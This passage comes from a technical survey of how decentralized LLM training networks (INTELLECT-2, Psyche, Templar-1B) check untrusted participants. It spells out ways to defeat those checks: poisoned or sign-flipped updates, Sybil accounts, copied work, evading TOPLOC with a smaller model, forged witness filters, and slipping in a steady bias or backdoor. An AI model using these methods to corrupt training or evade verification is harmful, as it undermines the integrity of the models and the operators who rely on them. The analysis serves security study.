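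The figure of 11 missing days is a rough estimate, and the report does not explain the gap. Pauses for joins can account for only a small part of it, since even 30 one-hour pauses would total a day and a quarter. Restarts, repeated work and rounds slower than the typical figures may account for the rest.

### PCCL, the library that replaced the private network

The engineers concluded that software written for data centers was wrong for the internet and began writing their own. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) presents the result, PCCL, which works over the public internet. In the paper's tests, it reached 25 gigabits per second between North America and Europe and 45 within western Europe. The fastest links in INTELLECT-1 had reached 4 gigabits per second, although the figures are not directly comparable.

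In PCCL, a central program called the master keeps track of the members and moves them through each operation together. A newcomer registers and then waits until the existing members vote to admit it. The nodes' software casts these votes at a set point in the training loop, and their purpose is to let newcomers in only at that point, not to vet them. Earlier internal versions let nodes come and go at any time, but Keiblinger and colleagues had to give this up because they found it produced an almost uncountable number of situations in which something could go wrong.

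If a node disappears during an all-reduce, PCCL cancels the operation and the remaining nodes can repeat it without that node. When Prime Intellect released the library, it said PCCL could handle losing a node at any time. The developers tested this for about eight hours at a time on each operating system, killing and starting nodes at random every half second to a second.

PCCL also has a check that Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe for INTELLECT-1. Each node sends the master a hash of the weights and optimizer state that all members should share. If one node's hash differs from the others', the master makes that node download a correct copy. This works because honest nodes' copies stay bit-for-bit identical. The check can catch a newcomer with a faulty copy or a node that has missed a round.

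PCCL makes crash tolerance much more reliable, but it would not stop a poisoned update. If an attacker's false numbers enter the average, every node applies that average and all the hashes agree. The hash function is also non-cryptographic, meaning its designers built it for speed and did not try to prevent anyone from finding two sets of weights with the same hash. Each node computes and reports its own hash, so a dishonest node could report the expected hash while holding different weights.

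### What changed when strangers could join

In 2025 Prime Intellect opened a run, INTELLECT-2, to participants it had not individually approved. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, rather than pretraining a new one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. The problems came from a collection of 259,000 mathematics questions and 26,000 programming exercises.

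*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) explains that the outsiders only generated the answers. Machines that the company trusted computed every update to the weights, so outsiders could not attack the run by sending false updates. A dishonest participant could still submit bad training data, but the company could check the text before using it.

The division worked because most of the computing went into generating answers, which outsiders could do. In each round the model generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and over the main experiments this took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. The participants also did not need fast connections to one another. They fetched new weights from the company's relay servers, generated answers at their own pace and uploaded the files. Meanwhile, the trusted machines trained on answers from an earlier version of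 the model. In smaller experiments, answers up to four versions old had not slowed learning.

To join, a participant installed the company's software, which tested the machine's GPU, memory, storage and connection. The node then registered on a blockchain and waited for a signed invitation from a central program, the orchestrator. According to Prime Intellect's guide to its shared GPU pools, the platform can take up to 10 to 15 minutes to verify a rented node. These checks tested only the equipment, so they couldn't show whether its owner intended to cheat.

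The company now expected hostile participants and took several other precautions. In INTELLECT-1, nodes had downloaded the model directly from one another. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this for INTELLECT-2 because it would have revealed participants' IP addresses to each other and allowed them to attack one another. The relay servers limited requests from each address and accepted traffic only from active members. Each participant checked the downloaded weights against a cryptographic checksum from the training machines and discarded them if they did not match.

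It is hard to tell how many strangers tested these protections. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name. Eight of those names also appear in the acknowledgments for INTELLECT-1, and two more, @samsja19 and @jackminong, look like the accounts of two of the report's authors.

### How TOPLOC checks generated text

A participant paid for answers can cheat by producing them with a smaller, cheaper model. To detect this, INTELLECT-2 used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which was developed for companies that sell access to language models. The method relies on the fact that checking text is faster than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one. A validator that already has the finished text can run all the tokens through the model in one pass, up to 100 times as fast.

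During that pass, the validator looks at the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes just before it chooses the next token. Different models produce very different lists. In the smallest model that Ong and colleagues tested, the list has 4,096 numbers for each token, so storing all of them would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC keeps a much smaller record:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the participant's software picks out the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state and notes their positions.
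2. It finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each of these positions. One with 128 coefficients is enough, because a curve with *k* coefficients can pass through any *k* points. The software does this in modular arithmetic, where only remainders count, to avoid rounding errors.
3. The participant submits the coefficients and the modulus, 258 bytes in all, along with the text.
4. The validator runs the text through the correct model, finds the 128 largest numbers for itself and compares them with the values that the polynomial gives at the same positions.

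Unlike BTARD's comparison of hashes, TOPLOC allows for small differences between GPUs. A computer stores each of these numbers in two parts, an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. At the usual 16-bit precision, the validator accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents among the 128, and where the exponents agree it allows the digits to differ slightly. Using only the largest numbers helps, because rounding errors affect small values most. In the tests, honest answers and altered ones fell well to either side of the limit:

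| How the participant produced the text | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Correct model, different GPUs or software | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they also list changes that TOPLOC may miss. Slight retraining of the model, very small changes to the prompt, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which saves the participant money, are all much harder to detect. A participant can also evade the check entirely by writing the text with a small model, running the finished text once through the large one, and submitting the large model's hidden states, which are genuine.

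INTELLECT-2 tested for that trick separately, using the probabilities the large model gave to the tokens in an answer. The large model usually gives high probabilities to tokens it wrote itself, while text from a small model also contains a cluster of tokens to which the large model gives almost no chance. Validators also checked whether participants had cut answers short to save work. An answer had to either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10 percent. A formula assigned problems based on each participant's address and the round, so nobody could pick easy ones.

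If a file failed, the participant was removed from the pool and lost money it had put up as a deposit, a penalty known in blockchain systems as "slashing". Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many files failed or whether anyone tried to cheat, so the run provides little evidence of how well the checks work against a determined attacker.

The design had a gap, because participants also scored their own answers, for instance by running the model's code against tests on their own machines. The validators checked that each reported score lay within the permitted range, but none of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list repeats the scoring. A participant could apparently have generated answers honestly, marked the wrong ones as right and the right ones as wrong, and passed the checks. Training would then have pushed the model toward mistakes. For mathematics, at least, this would be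 easy to prevent, because comparing an answer with the known solution takes almost no computing.

The trusted machines offered some protection against bad data that got through, because they limited the length of every gradient to 0.1. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this limit to address unstable training, but it also restricted how far a single bad batch could move the model, since it was fixed and the operator's own machines applied it. INTELLECT-1's clip was neither fixed nor applied by the operator's own machines.

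Recording the hidden states for the checks slowed the participants by only about 1 percent. The validators tested a random selection of the files and usually finished within a minute, while sending out a new version of the weights took 14 minutes on average. Since the trusted machines were training on earlier answers in the meantime, the checks hardly delayed them. Cryptographic proofs can show with near certainty that a computation was correct, but they are still much slower. Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights, compared with a quarter of a millisecond for TOPLOC.

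In pretraining, checking a node's work by repeating it takes about as much computing as the work itself. The node already processes all the tokens in a passage of existing text at once, so a validator has no faster method. The company could check strangers' work with little computing in INTELLECT-2 because it had given them work that is much faster to check than to do.

The company used reinforcement learning again for its next model, but apparently without outside participants. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes asynchronous training with PRIME-RL, the software also used for INTELLECT-2. Its infrastructure chapter covers the training software, the collection of tasks and a system of isolated environments for running code the model writes, but has no section on checking the work of untrusted machines.

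## Psyche: on-chain coordination, witnesses and repeated work

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect kept outsiders away from the weights by having them only generate text. In Psyche, a training network from Nous Research, the startup behind the Hermes language models, every node computes updates to the weights and sends them directly to the other nodes. Nous Research's list of releases dates Psyche to 14 May 2025. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of members and starts each phase of training, and randomly chosen nodes called witnesses confirm that results have arrived. To check that the results were correct, Nous Research planned to have nodes repeat some of one another's work. This check was unfinished when Psyche launched, and there is little sign that the company has enabled it since.

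### Sending a small part of every update

DiLoCo saves bandwidth by letting nodes train alone for a hundred steps or more, while Psyche's nodes exchange updates at every step but send only a small part of each one. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) described the basic method, Decoupled Momentum Optimization, which Templar-1B also used. DisTrO is Nous Research's name for the family of optimizers that grew out of DeMo.

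Each node keeps its own momentum, a running sum of the gradients it has computed in which older gradients count for less. At every step, it cuts this momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns. JPEG compression uses the same transform on patches of an image, where most of the patterns are faint. The node picks the *k* strongest patterns in each block, sends their strengths and positions to the other nodes, and subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum. Whatever it didn't send stays in the momentum and may be sent in a later step.

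The nodes then add up all the selections and reverse the transform, which gives a combined momentum *M* with one number for each weight. In the main version of the algorithm, only the sign of that number matters:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\mathrm{sgn}(M_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate, and λ is a small constant that pulls the weights toward zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves up or down by exactly η.

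In one test, Peng and colleagues trained a model with about 1.2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Ordinary training sent 2,417 megabytes per GPU at every step, while DeMo with *k* set to 16 sent 55 megabytes, 44 times less. The DeMo-trained model also scored slightly higher on three standard benchmarks. In a smaller test, where the researchers tuned ordinary training more thoroughly, the model learned somewhat more per step with ordinary training than with DeMo.

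Downloads shrink less than uploads, because each node must fetch the selections of all the others. If 24 nodes each uploaded 55 megabytes per step, each would download almost 1.3 gigabytes. But every node receives every individual update and could examine it, which INTELLECT-1's ring did not allow.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the main description of Psyche, presents two changes to DeMo. First, a run can use a 1-bit format in which nodes send the position and sign of each selected pattern but not its strength. This cuts traffic by a further factor of more than three, and according to Nous Research the strengths carried practically no useful information. Second, nodes begin the next step while the results of the last one are still in transit, so they don't have to wait for the network, but each update takes effect one step late.

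### What the blockchain protects

Psyche divides the work among three kinds of program. Clients run on GPU nodes and train the model. A data provider supplies the text, either from each client's own copy or from a server. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that every computer in the Solana network executes, so no single computer can alter the outcome.

The coordinator takes a run through repeating cycles, which Nous Research calls epochs. It waits until a minimum number of clients have connected, then starts a warmup phase in which they download and load the model. If too many disconnect during warmup, it goes back to waiting. For each training step, the coordinator issues a random seed that determines which text each client trains on and which clients serve as witnesses. The clients train and share their results, and the witnesses report to the coordinator what they have received.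 After a set number of steps, for example 500, the run enters a cooldown phase, in which selected clients save a checkpoint. New clients can join when the next epoch starts. Nous Research chose this design so that owners could withdraw their GPUs at fairly short notice when someone offered to pay more for them.

This arrangement protects the order of events and the membership list. A participant can't choose easy data, appoint itself witness or push the run into its next phase early. The seeds also make it possible to work out afterwards who should have trained on what, which is necessary for checking work by repeating it.

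The coordinator cannot verify that a client did the arithmetic, because updates travel directly between nodes and never reach it. A client that sent random signs at random positions, on time at every step, would look the same in the coordinator's records as one that had trained. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes Psyche as "secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain", but that consensus secures only the coordinator's records, not the model's weights.

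The same gap affects the data. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) reported that Nous Research hoped the blockchain's audit trail would make it possible to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training text. A record of assignments would help an investigator narrow down the suspects. But the text comes from the data provider, so the investigator would also need copies of what each client received and sent.

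Psyche connects nodes through Iroh, a networking library that identifies each node by a cryptographic key and encrypts all traffic. Iroh connects about 90 percent of pairs directly, even through home firewalls, and sends the rest through relays. A node announces its result by publishing a hash of the file, which lets the nodes that download the file check whether it was altered in transit. Like INTELLECT-1's private network, these measures stop impersonation and tampering by outsiders. They don't prevent a Sybil attack, because anyone can generate any number of keys.

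A newcomer can download the model from Hugging Face, where selected clients upload a checkpoint after each epoch, or request different layers from different clients. In the second case, a dishonest client could supply an altered layer. Comparing hashes, as PCCL does, would not work here because, according to Nous Research, the copies on different Psyche nodes vary slightly. *Democratizing AI* mentions no other test of the downloaded weights.

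### What a witness proves

*Democratizing AI* says that witnesses verify "liveness and correctness", but the procedure it describes checks only liveness. A witness collects the results that arrive during a step and sends the coordinator a compact record of them. This record shows that the other clients shared something, but a file of random numbers would also pass.

The compact record is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a result, the witness runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Anyone can later check for a result by computing the same positions and reading the bits there. If any of those bits is 0, the witness never added the result. If all are 1, the witness probably did, but other results may have set the same bits.

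Suppose a witness adds 100 results to a filter of 1,024 bits, using 7 hash functions. It sets a bit 700 times, sometimes hitting one that is already 1. Any given bit escapes all 700 with a probability of about 50.5 percent, so about 49.5 percent of the bits end up as 1. A result that never arrived passes the test only if all 7 of its positions fall on such bits:

$$\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{700}\right)^{7} \approx 0.495^{7} \approx 0.007$$

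The filter therefore reports 1 in 137 missing results as present. It takes up 128 bytes, while a list of 100 ordinary 32-byte hashes would take 3,200. One goal of Psyche's test network was to keep blockchain transactions to a minimum. Nous Research considered a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that gives a definite answer, but accepted occasional errors for efficiency.

An error rate of 0.7 percent does little harm when machines fail by accident. More witnesses might not lower it, though, because if they all received the same results and used the same hash functions, their filters would be identical, including the errors. A dishonest witness could also vouch for every possible result by setting every bit to 1. The coordinator could easily guard against this by rejecting filters with too many ones, but *Democratizing AI* does not say whether it does.

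### Removing dead nodes and stopping the run

When a client fails to receive another's result, it sends the coordinator a health check, in effect a vote that the other client is dead. After enough votes, the coordinator removes that client, and the remaining clients train on the text it missed. INTELLECT-1 lost a crashed node's last 38 minutes of work. Psyche loses at most a step or so, because its nodes exchange results at every step.

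The votes show only whether a client responds. A free-rider could copy another client's update, change a few entries so that the hash differed, and never receive a negative vote. Several dishonest clients could also vote against an honest one, though the number needed depends on a threshold that Nous Research does not give.

If too few witnesses report to form a quorum, the coordinator ends the epoch early, the clients save a checkpoint, and the run waits for members again. The same happens when the number of clients falls below the minimum. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, a software company that helped develop Psyche, describes this as a pause that lasts until new nodes join.

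Setting the quorum involves a trade-off between false reports and stoppages. Nous Research gives no figures, so suppose that a run has 24 clients, 6 of which belong to one attacker, and that the coordinator picks 5 witnesses at random for each step. The attacker can put a false report on record if its own clients fill the quorum, and can stop the run if its silence leaves too few honest witnesses:

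| Quorum | Steps in which the attacker can fill the quorum alone | Steps in which the attacker can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6% | 36.6% |

The higher quorum makes false reports rare but would let this attacker stop training within three steps on average. Every participant must go through a checkpoint and a new warmup after each stop, so a quarter of the clients could almost halt the run without sending any bad updates. The operator could look up which witnesses had stayed silent and, in a whitelisted run, expel their owner.

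### Comparing two versions of the same work

To detect false updates, Nous Research planned to give the same text to more than one client and compare the results. BTARD's validators also repeat other nodes' work, but they compare hashes, which requires an exact match. Nous Research considers exact matching difficult in Psyche, though not impossible.

Part of the difficulty is that computers store decimals with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store the extra digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between machines and even between two GPUs of the same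 type. Tensor parallelism, in which a node divides each matrix among several GPUs, adds further variation. Each difference is tiny, but training repeats such operations billions of times.

DeMo's compression can then turn a tiny difference into a visible one. If a node sends the 16 strongest patterns in a block and the sixteenth and seventeenth are almost equally strong, a rounding error determines which of those two it sends. Two honest nodes may therefore send different patterns after nearly identical calculations.

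Nous Research also points out that the choice depends on each node's own version of the model, but the node's momentum probably matters more. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the momentum faded by only 0.1 percent per step, so a gradient that a node had not yet sent kept more than a third of its strength after 1,000 steps. Two nodes training on the same text therefore still hold different unsent gradients from the texts they trained on before. A checker could remove this difference by starting from the other node's momentum, but the momentum contains as many numbers as the model. For a model with 40 billion weights, the checker would have to transfer 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

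Psyche would therefore have to accept results that are merely similar. Nous Research proposed to measure, over many honest nodes, how much such results normally vary, using three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of elements that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. It takes no account of order or size, so an attacker can keep the right elements and shuffle their values.
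- The Manhattan distance is the total of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers.
- The Hamming distance is the number of places where two lists differ. It counts a huge error and a slight one the same.

Under the standard definition of Manhattan distance, an attacker can't fool the measure with changes that cancel each other out, although *Democratizing AI* says this is possible. The standard definition adds up the size of each difference and ignores its direction. However, an attacker can still concentrate the whole permitted change in a few entries, a weakness the measure shares with norm clipping.

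An example shows how the three work together. Suppose a node using the 1-bit format sends four patterns from a block, with plus signs at positions 3 and 15 and minus signs at positions 8 and 40. For the two distances, this result becomes a list with 1 for each plus, −1 for each minus and 0 everywhere else. The table compares the result with three others for the same text.

| Second result | Jaccard index of the positions | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
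|---|---|---|---|
| Honest node that sent position 52 in place of 40 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker who exchanged the signs at 3 and 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Attacker who replaced position 40 with one that suits the attack | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

The exchanged signs get a perfect Jaccard score and the same Hamming distance as the honest result, so only the Manhattan distance reveals them. This supports Nous Research's argument that each measure catches what the others miss. But the last attacker matches the honest node on all three. The measures count how much two results differ, and this attacker's result differs from the first node's exactly as much as an honest one might, but in a place the attacker chose.

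Any limit on these measures therefore risks failing honest nodes or letting attackers through. If a strict limit wrongly fails one honest result in 1,000 and the network checks one result per step, a run of 11,000 steps will produce about 11 false accusations. If a network of 24 nodes expelled every node that failed, it could lose nearly half of its honest nodes by the end. A lax limit would leave room for what Nous Research calls "subtle and consistent influence" by attackers. The company wrote that experiments were needed to determine how far an attacker could push a model this way. One possible improvement is to track each node over many steps, as Karimireddy and colleagues do with averaged gradients.

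Repeating work also takes computing power away from training. If the network duplicates 5 percent of the batches, it loses about 5 percent of its capacity, and an attacker who cheats on a single batch goes undetected 95 percent of the time.

### Whether anyone switched the checks on

In 2025, Nous Research wrote that it had a theoretical model for verification but that a practical implementation was "still an open problem". LambdaClass was also tentative, writing that selected nodes "should recompute" the work of others and that similarity measures "are being explored".

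Later material does not indicate that this changed. A copy of the front page of Psyche's documentation, saved in March 2026, describes a system for parties who do not trust one another, but it uses the future tense for the protection, saying that the protocol "will ensure" that the model stays coherent. Neither the announcement of Hermes 4.3 nor Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, which introduced the runs that followed Consilience, mentions repeated work, a failed comparison or an expelled node. The developers may have added the checks without announcing them. But Nous would have had good reason to advertise a working solution, so the checks probably did not protect any of the runs described below.

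### Whether signs limit an oversized update

Psyche's use of signs may give it some unintended protection against oversized updates. Nous Research and Peng and colleagues both present it as a way to train efficiently, and neither discusses attackers in that connection. The explanation below is inferred from the algorithm.

In the earlier example, an attacker's −14.13 outweighed 13 honest nodes and moved the plain average for one weight to −1. DeMo's final step would keep only the sign of that average, so the weight would still move in the wrong direction, but only by η, the same distance as in any other step. An attacker could no longer wreck the model in a single round, but it could still decide the direction of every weight in every step by sending numbers large enough to outweigh everyone else's. After enough steps, that would do just as much damage.

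The 1-bit format removes this advantage as well. Each node has one vote per pattern, so 13 votes of +1 outweigh the attacker's −1. Every update also has the same length, because every node sends the same number of patterns per block, all at the same strength. This has the same effect as norm clipping with a fixed limit, which INTELLECT-1's clip at six standard deviations did not provide.

But honest nodes rarely agree as closely as in the example. If they split 7 to 6, one hostile vote produces a tie. They also choose different patterns. With 16 patterns per node, 14 nodes can vote on at most 224 of the 4,096 in a block, so an attacker can pick a pattern that no other node votes on. When the nodes reverse the transform, that vote spreads over all the weights in the block and determines the sign wherever the honest contributions nearly cancel out. An attacker could therefore still introduce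 a small, steady bias or a backdoor.

The limit also depends on receiving nodes rejecting any file that contains numbers other than plus and minus one, lists a position twice or includes too many patterns. *Democratizing AI* does not mention such a check, although it would take little computation. Operators can also turn the 1-bit format on or off for each run. Even with the format and the check in place, an attacker could gain extra votes through a Sybil attack.

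### The 15-billion-weight test

Nous Research first tested the software in December 2024, five months before the release. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the test trained a model with 15 billion weights for more than 11,000 steps. The computing power came from established GPU suppliers (Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster) rather than anonymous volunteers.

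The company reported that adding nodes from data centers during training had increased its speed, and that individual node failures had had "zero impact". It did not say how many nodes failed or whether several failed at once, which had forced INTELLECT-1 back to a checkpoint. The test therefore supports a claim of crash tolerance, though with little detail, and provides no evidence about the other two properties.

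The announcement also said that Nous Research would at first admit only whitelisted computers to the public test network, screen their owners centrally and move to permissionless entry over time. Participants were to receive some form of reward. The cofounder Karan Malhotra told Fortune, as SiliconANGLE reported, that the company thought of contributing idle GPUs "less as a donation but more as a transaction". Payment gives participants a reason to free-ride, and without repeated work the whitelist was the main protection against it.

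### Consilience

The first run on the public network trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights. Nous Research planned to use 20 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as INTELLECT-1 used. Most of the text was to come from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and the rest from text in other languages and a large collection of computer code. The company wanted the model to represent human writing broadly, and it did not select the data to raise benchmark scores.

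Consilience was too large to train on gaming PCs, although LambdaClass had written that people could contribute with such machines and Nous Research had expected the network to include the 4090, a gaming GPU. Every client needed the whole model, whose weights alone take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Nous Research described the model as compact enough to train on a single DGX, a server with eight data-center GPUs. In October 2025, someone building a PC around a 5090, the 4090's successor, asked on Nous Research's forum how likely they were to be able to contribute meaningfully.

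Consilience ended far short of its target. The checkpoint that outside researchers later evaluated had been trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 percent of the planned total. The run still used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research called it the largest distributed pretraining run ever by both model size and amount of data.

The company explained the change in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a move "from provability to performance". Consilience had shown that a model of this size could be trained over the internet, and the company now wanted to produce better models. Psyche would run several smaller experiments in parallel to find the best mixture of training data for future models. The announcement reports no attack, technical failure or shortage of computers.

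The time required may have been a factor. Nous Research later reported a speed of 144,000 tokens per second for a model of similar size. At that rate, training on 20 trillion tokens would take almost four and a half years, and the checkpoint's 1.2 trillion would take about 96 days. Consilience may have run at a different speed, since the number of nodes and the length of the texts both affect it, but the company would have needed a much larger network to finish while the model was still useful.

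### Hermes 4.3

That speed comes from the training of Hermes 4.3, which *Introducing Hermes 4.3* calls Nous Research's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. This was not a pretraining run, because the company started from Seed-OSS-36B, a finished base model with 36 billion weights from the Chinese company ByteDance. The run used 24 nodes in data centers connected over the open internet. The nodes kept training while they exchanged updates, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes had stopped during each exchange. Each exchange took less time than the training it overlapped with, so the nodes did not have to wait for it. The company reported throughput on a par with ordinary centralized training.

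Nous Research also trained the same model conventionally, with AdamW, and the Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks. The difference could be due to the change of optimizer or, with only one run of each kind, to chance. Still, the result makes a large loss of quality from DeMo's compression unlikely.

Nous Research described the Hermes run as stable throughout and did not name the owners of the 24 nodes or explain how it had admitted them. *The Next Phase of Psyche* had promised runs that the smart contracts would coordinate "with no human intermediary", but Nous Research did not say in either announcement that it had lifted the whitelist. The run also used tensor parallelism, which the company had named as one reason two honest nodes can get different results from the same text.

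## Templar-1B: paying strangers by the measured value of their updates

Nous Research relied on a whitelist because it had no working test for false updates. Templar AI, which runs a training project on the Bittensor blockchain, did not use one. In May 2025, Lidin and colleagues reported on Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion weights that anyone could help train. As far as they know, it was "the first truly permissionless pre-training LLM run". The text-to-image run of 2021 had apparently also admitted volunteers without approval, but Templar-1B's participants did not have to identify themselves and received tokens as payment.

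The project's scoring system, Gauntlet, measures how much an update improves the model without checking how the participant produced it. Lidin and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted participants to find better calculations, whereas recomputation, the method in BTARD, requires everyone to perform a prescribed one. Participants received a training script they were free to change. According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an information site's profile of the project, the unmodified script was too weak to keep a place in the run. A validator that compared hashes would have flagged participants for making the improvements the operators wanted.

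### Registration and the price of an identity

Bittensor has its own currency, TAO, and hosts many separate projects called subnets, each of which pays for a different kind of work. Miners do the work, and validators score them. A miner joins by registering a cryptographic key and paying a fee. Under Bittensor's rules of February 2025, most subnets had 256 places, of which validators could take up to 64. Miners can fill the places that validators leave empty, which may be why Templar gives a figure of up to 250 registered participants. When a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-earning member, but Bittensor protects new members from replacement for 13.7 hours by default.

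The fee is the main obstacle to a Sybil attack. Under the default settings in Bittensor's *Registration burn*, which may differ from those during the run, the fee rises by 26 percent with each registration and halves every 72 minutes. Someone who registers 15 accounts at once pays about 119 times the starting fee. Three registrations double the fee and 72 minutes bring it back down, so someone who registers three accounts every 72 minutes gets all 15 in under five hours for about 19 times the starting fee.

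The fee also does nothing to discourage cheating after registration, because by default the miner loses the whole amount whatever it does next. According to the Bittensor guide, a registered miner "has nothing left at stake". A miner who cheated on Templar-1B risked losing future pay and its place, which it could regain by paying another fee, whereas participants in INTELLECT-2 could lose a deposit.

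### Storage buckets in place of direct connections

Templar-1B's participants exchanged updates through cloud storage instead of connecting to one another. Each rented a bucket, a kind of online folder, and used the blockchain to share the key for reading it. At the end of each round, which lasted 84 seconds according to Learn Bittensor, participants had to upload their updates during a short period called the put window, and they downloaded the others' updates. The storage system's timestamps and the blockchain's clock showed who had uploaded too early or too late.

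Sharing updates through cloud storage buckets avoided trouble with home firewalls and kept uploads small, because each participant uploaded an update only once and the provider distributed it. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a paper on the optimizer for the project's later runs, points out that cloud providers have plenty of bandwidth for the many downloads. The buckets also kept a timestamped record of each update, which INTELLECT-1's ring did not provide. The disadvantage, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, is that all communication depends on the cloud provider.

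A crashed participant delayed nobody, because each round ended on schedule. But the open buckets also made it easy to copy other people's work.

### How the validator scored an update

Participants compressed their updates with DeMo, the method on which Psyche's optimizers also build. To score the update Δ from one participant, a validator measures the model's error *L* on some random text *D*, applies the update to a copy of the model and measures again:

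$$\mathrm{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

A positive score means the error fell. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate used in training because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that with larger steps, scores were more often negative and the participants' ranking changed more from one test to the next.

Even so, the raw scores were a poor basis for pay. A participant working the same way could get very different scores in successive rounds. The validator also had time to score only five participants per round, so it could not fairly compare one participant's current score with another's from an hour earlier. But within a single round, the order of the scores was a good guide to quality, and participants who had processed more text tended to rank higher.

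Gauntlet therefore ranks participants by score and ignores the size of the differences. It treats each group of five as players in a match and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, which works like a chess rating but allows more than two players. If two participants lower the error by 0.012 and 0.009 in one round and by 0.004 and 0.003 in the next, both look three times worse by raw score, but their ranks stay the same.

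Scoring five participants per round leaves long gaps between one participant's scores. With 250 participants, each would be scored once every 50 rounds on average, or about every 70 minutes.

### The test for copied work

A participant could wait for someone else to upload a good update, copy it and post it before the window closed. One owner could also register several accounts and upload the same update from each. The LossScore alone would reward both tactics.

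To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own batch of text in every round. The validator computes the LossScore twice, once on the assigned batch and once on random text, and uses the comparison to update a running average μ:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\mathrm{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \mathrm{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned batch and −1 if it helped more on the random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest participant should mostly get +1. If that happens nine times out of ten, μ settles around 0.8. To a copied update, the assigned batch is text like any other, so +1 and −1 are about equally likely and μ stays near 0. The participant's overall score is the product of this average and the rating:

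$$\mathrm{PeerScore} = \mu \times \mathrm{LossRating}$$

A copier's score therefore also stays near zero, though it varies somewhat by chance. Lidin and colleagues do not give the value of γ, which determines how quickly old results fade. If γ were 0.9, a copier's μ would typically vary by about 0.23 in either direction.

The formula does not prevent duplicate submissions. Participants must train on their assigned batch but may add other text, so the owner of two accounts could train one update on both assigned batches and upload it from both. The update would then tend to do better on each account's assigned batch than on random text. Lidin and colleagues do not discuss this case. A validator could search for identical files, but the owner could avoid detection by changing a few entries.

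### Fast checks and the 0.75 penalty

Between full evaluations, the validator runs less compute-intensive checks on a larger group, which always includes the participants whose updates currently enter the average. A participant fails by uploading nothing, missing the put window or sending a file in the wrong format.

Another check tests whether the participant has an up-to-date copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues had let the copies drift apart in an earlier version, but then the validator could not easily tell whether a poor score came from poor work or from a difference between the copies. Now each participant also sends two weights from every tensor, *N* in total, and the validator compares them with its own:

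$$\mathrm{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

In each round, training moves every weight up or down by the learning rate α. Dividing the average difference by α therefore gives the approximate number of missed steps, and a participant fails if the result is above 3.

Lidin and colleagues call this measure a heuristic, and it can understate how far behind a participant is. If a weight moves up in one round and down in the next, a participant that missed both rounds still has the right value. If the directions were random, a participant three rounds behind would score 1.5 on average, and it would have to fall about 15 rounds behind to exceed the limit.

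Every failure multiplies μ by 0.75. Suppose a participant with a μ of 0.8 and a rating of 30 loses its connection and fails three checks in a row. Pay depends on the square of the score, for reasons explained below. If the lowest score on the subnet is 0 and the other participants' scores hardly change, the penalties have this effect:

| Failed checks | μ | PeerScore | Pay compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
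| 0 | 0.80 | 24.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 18.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 13.5 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 10.1 | 18% |

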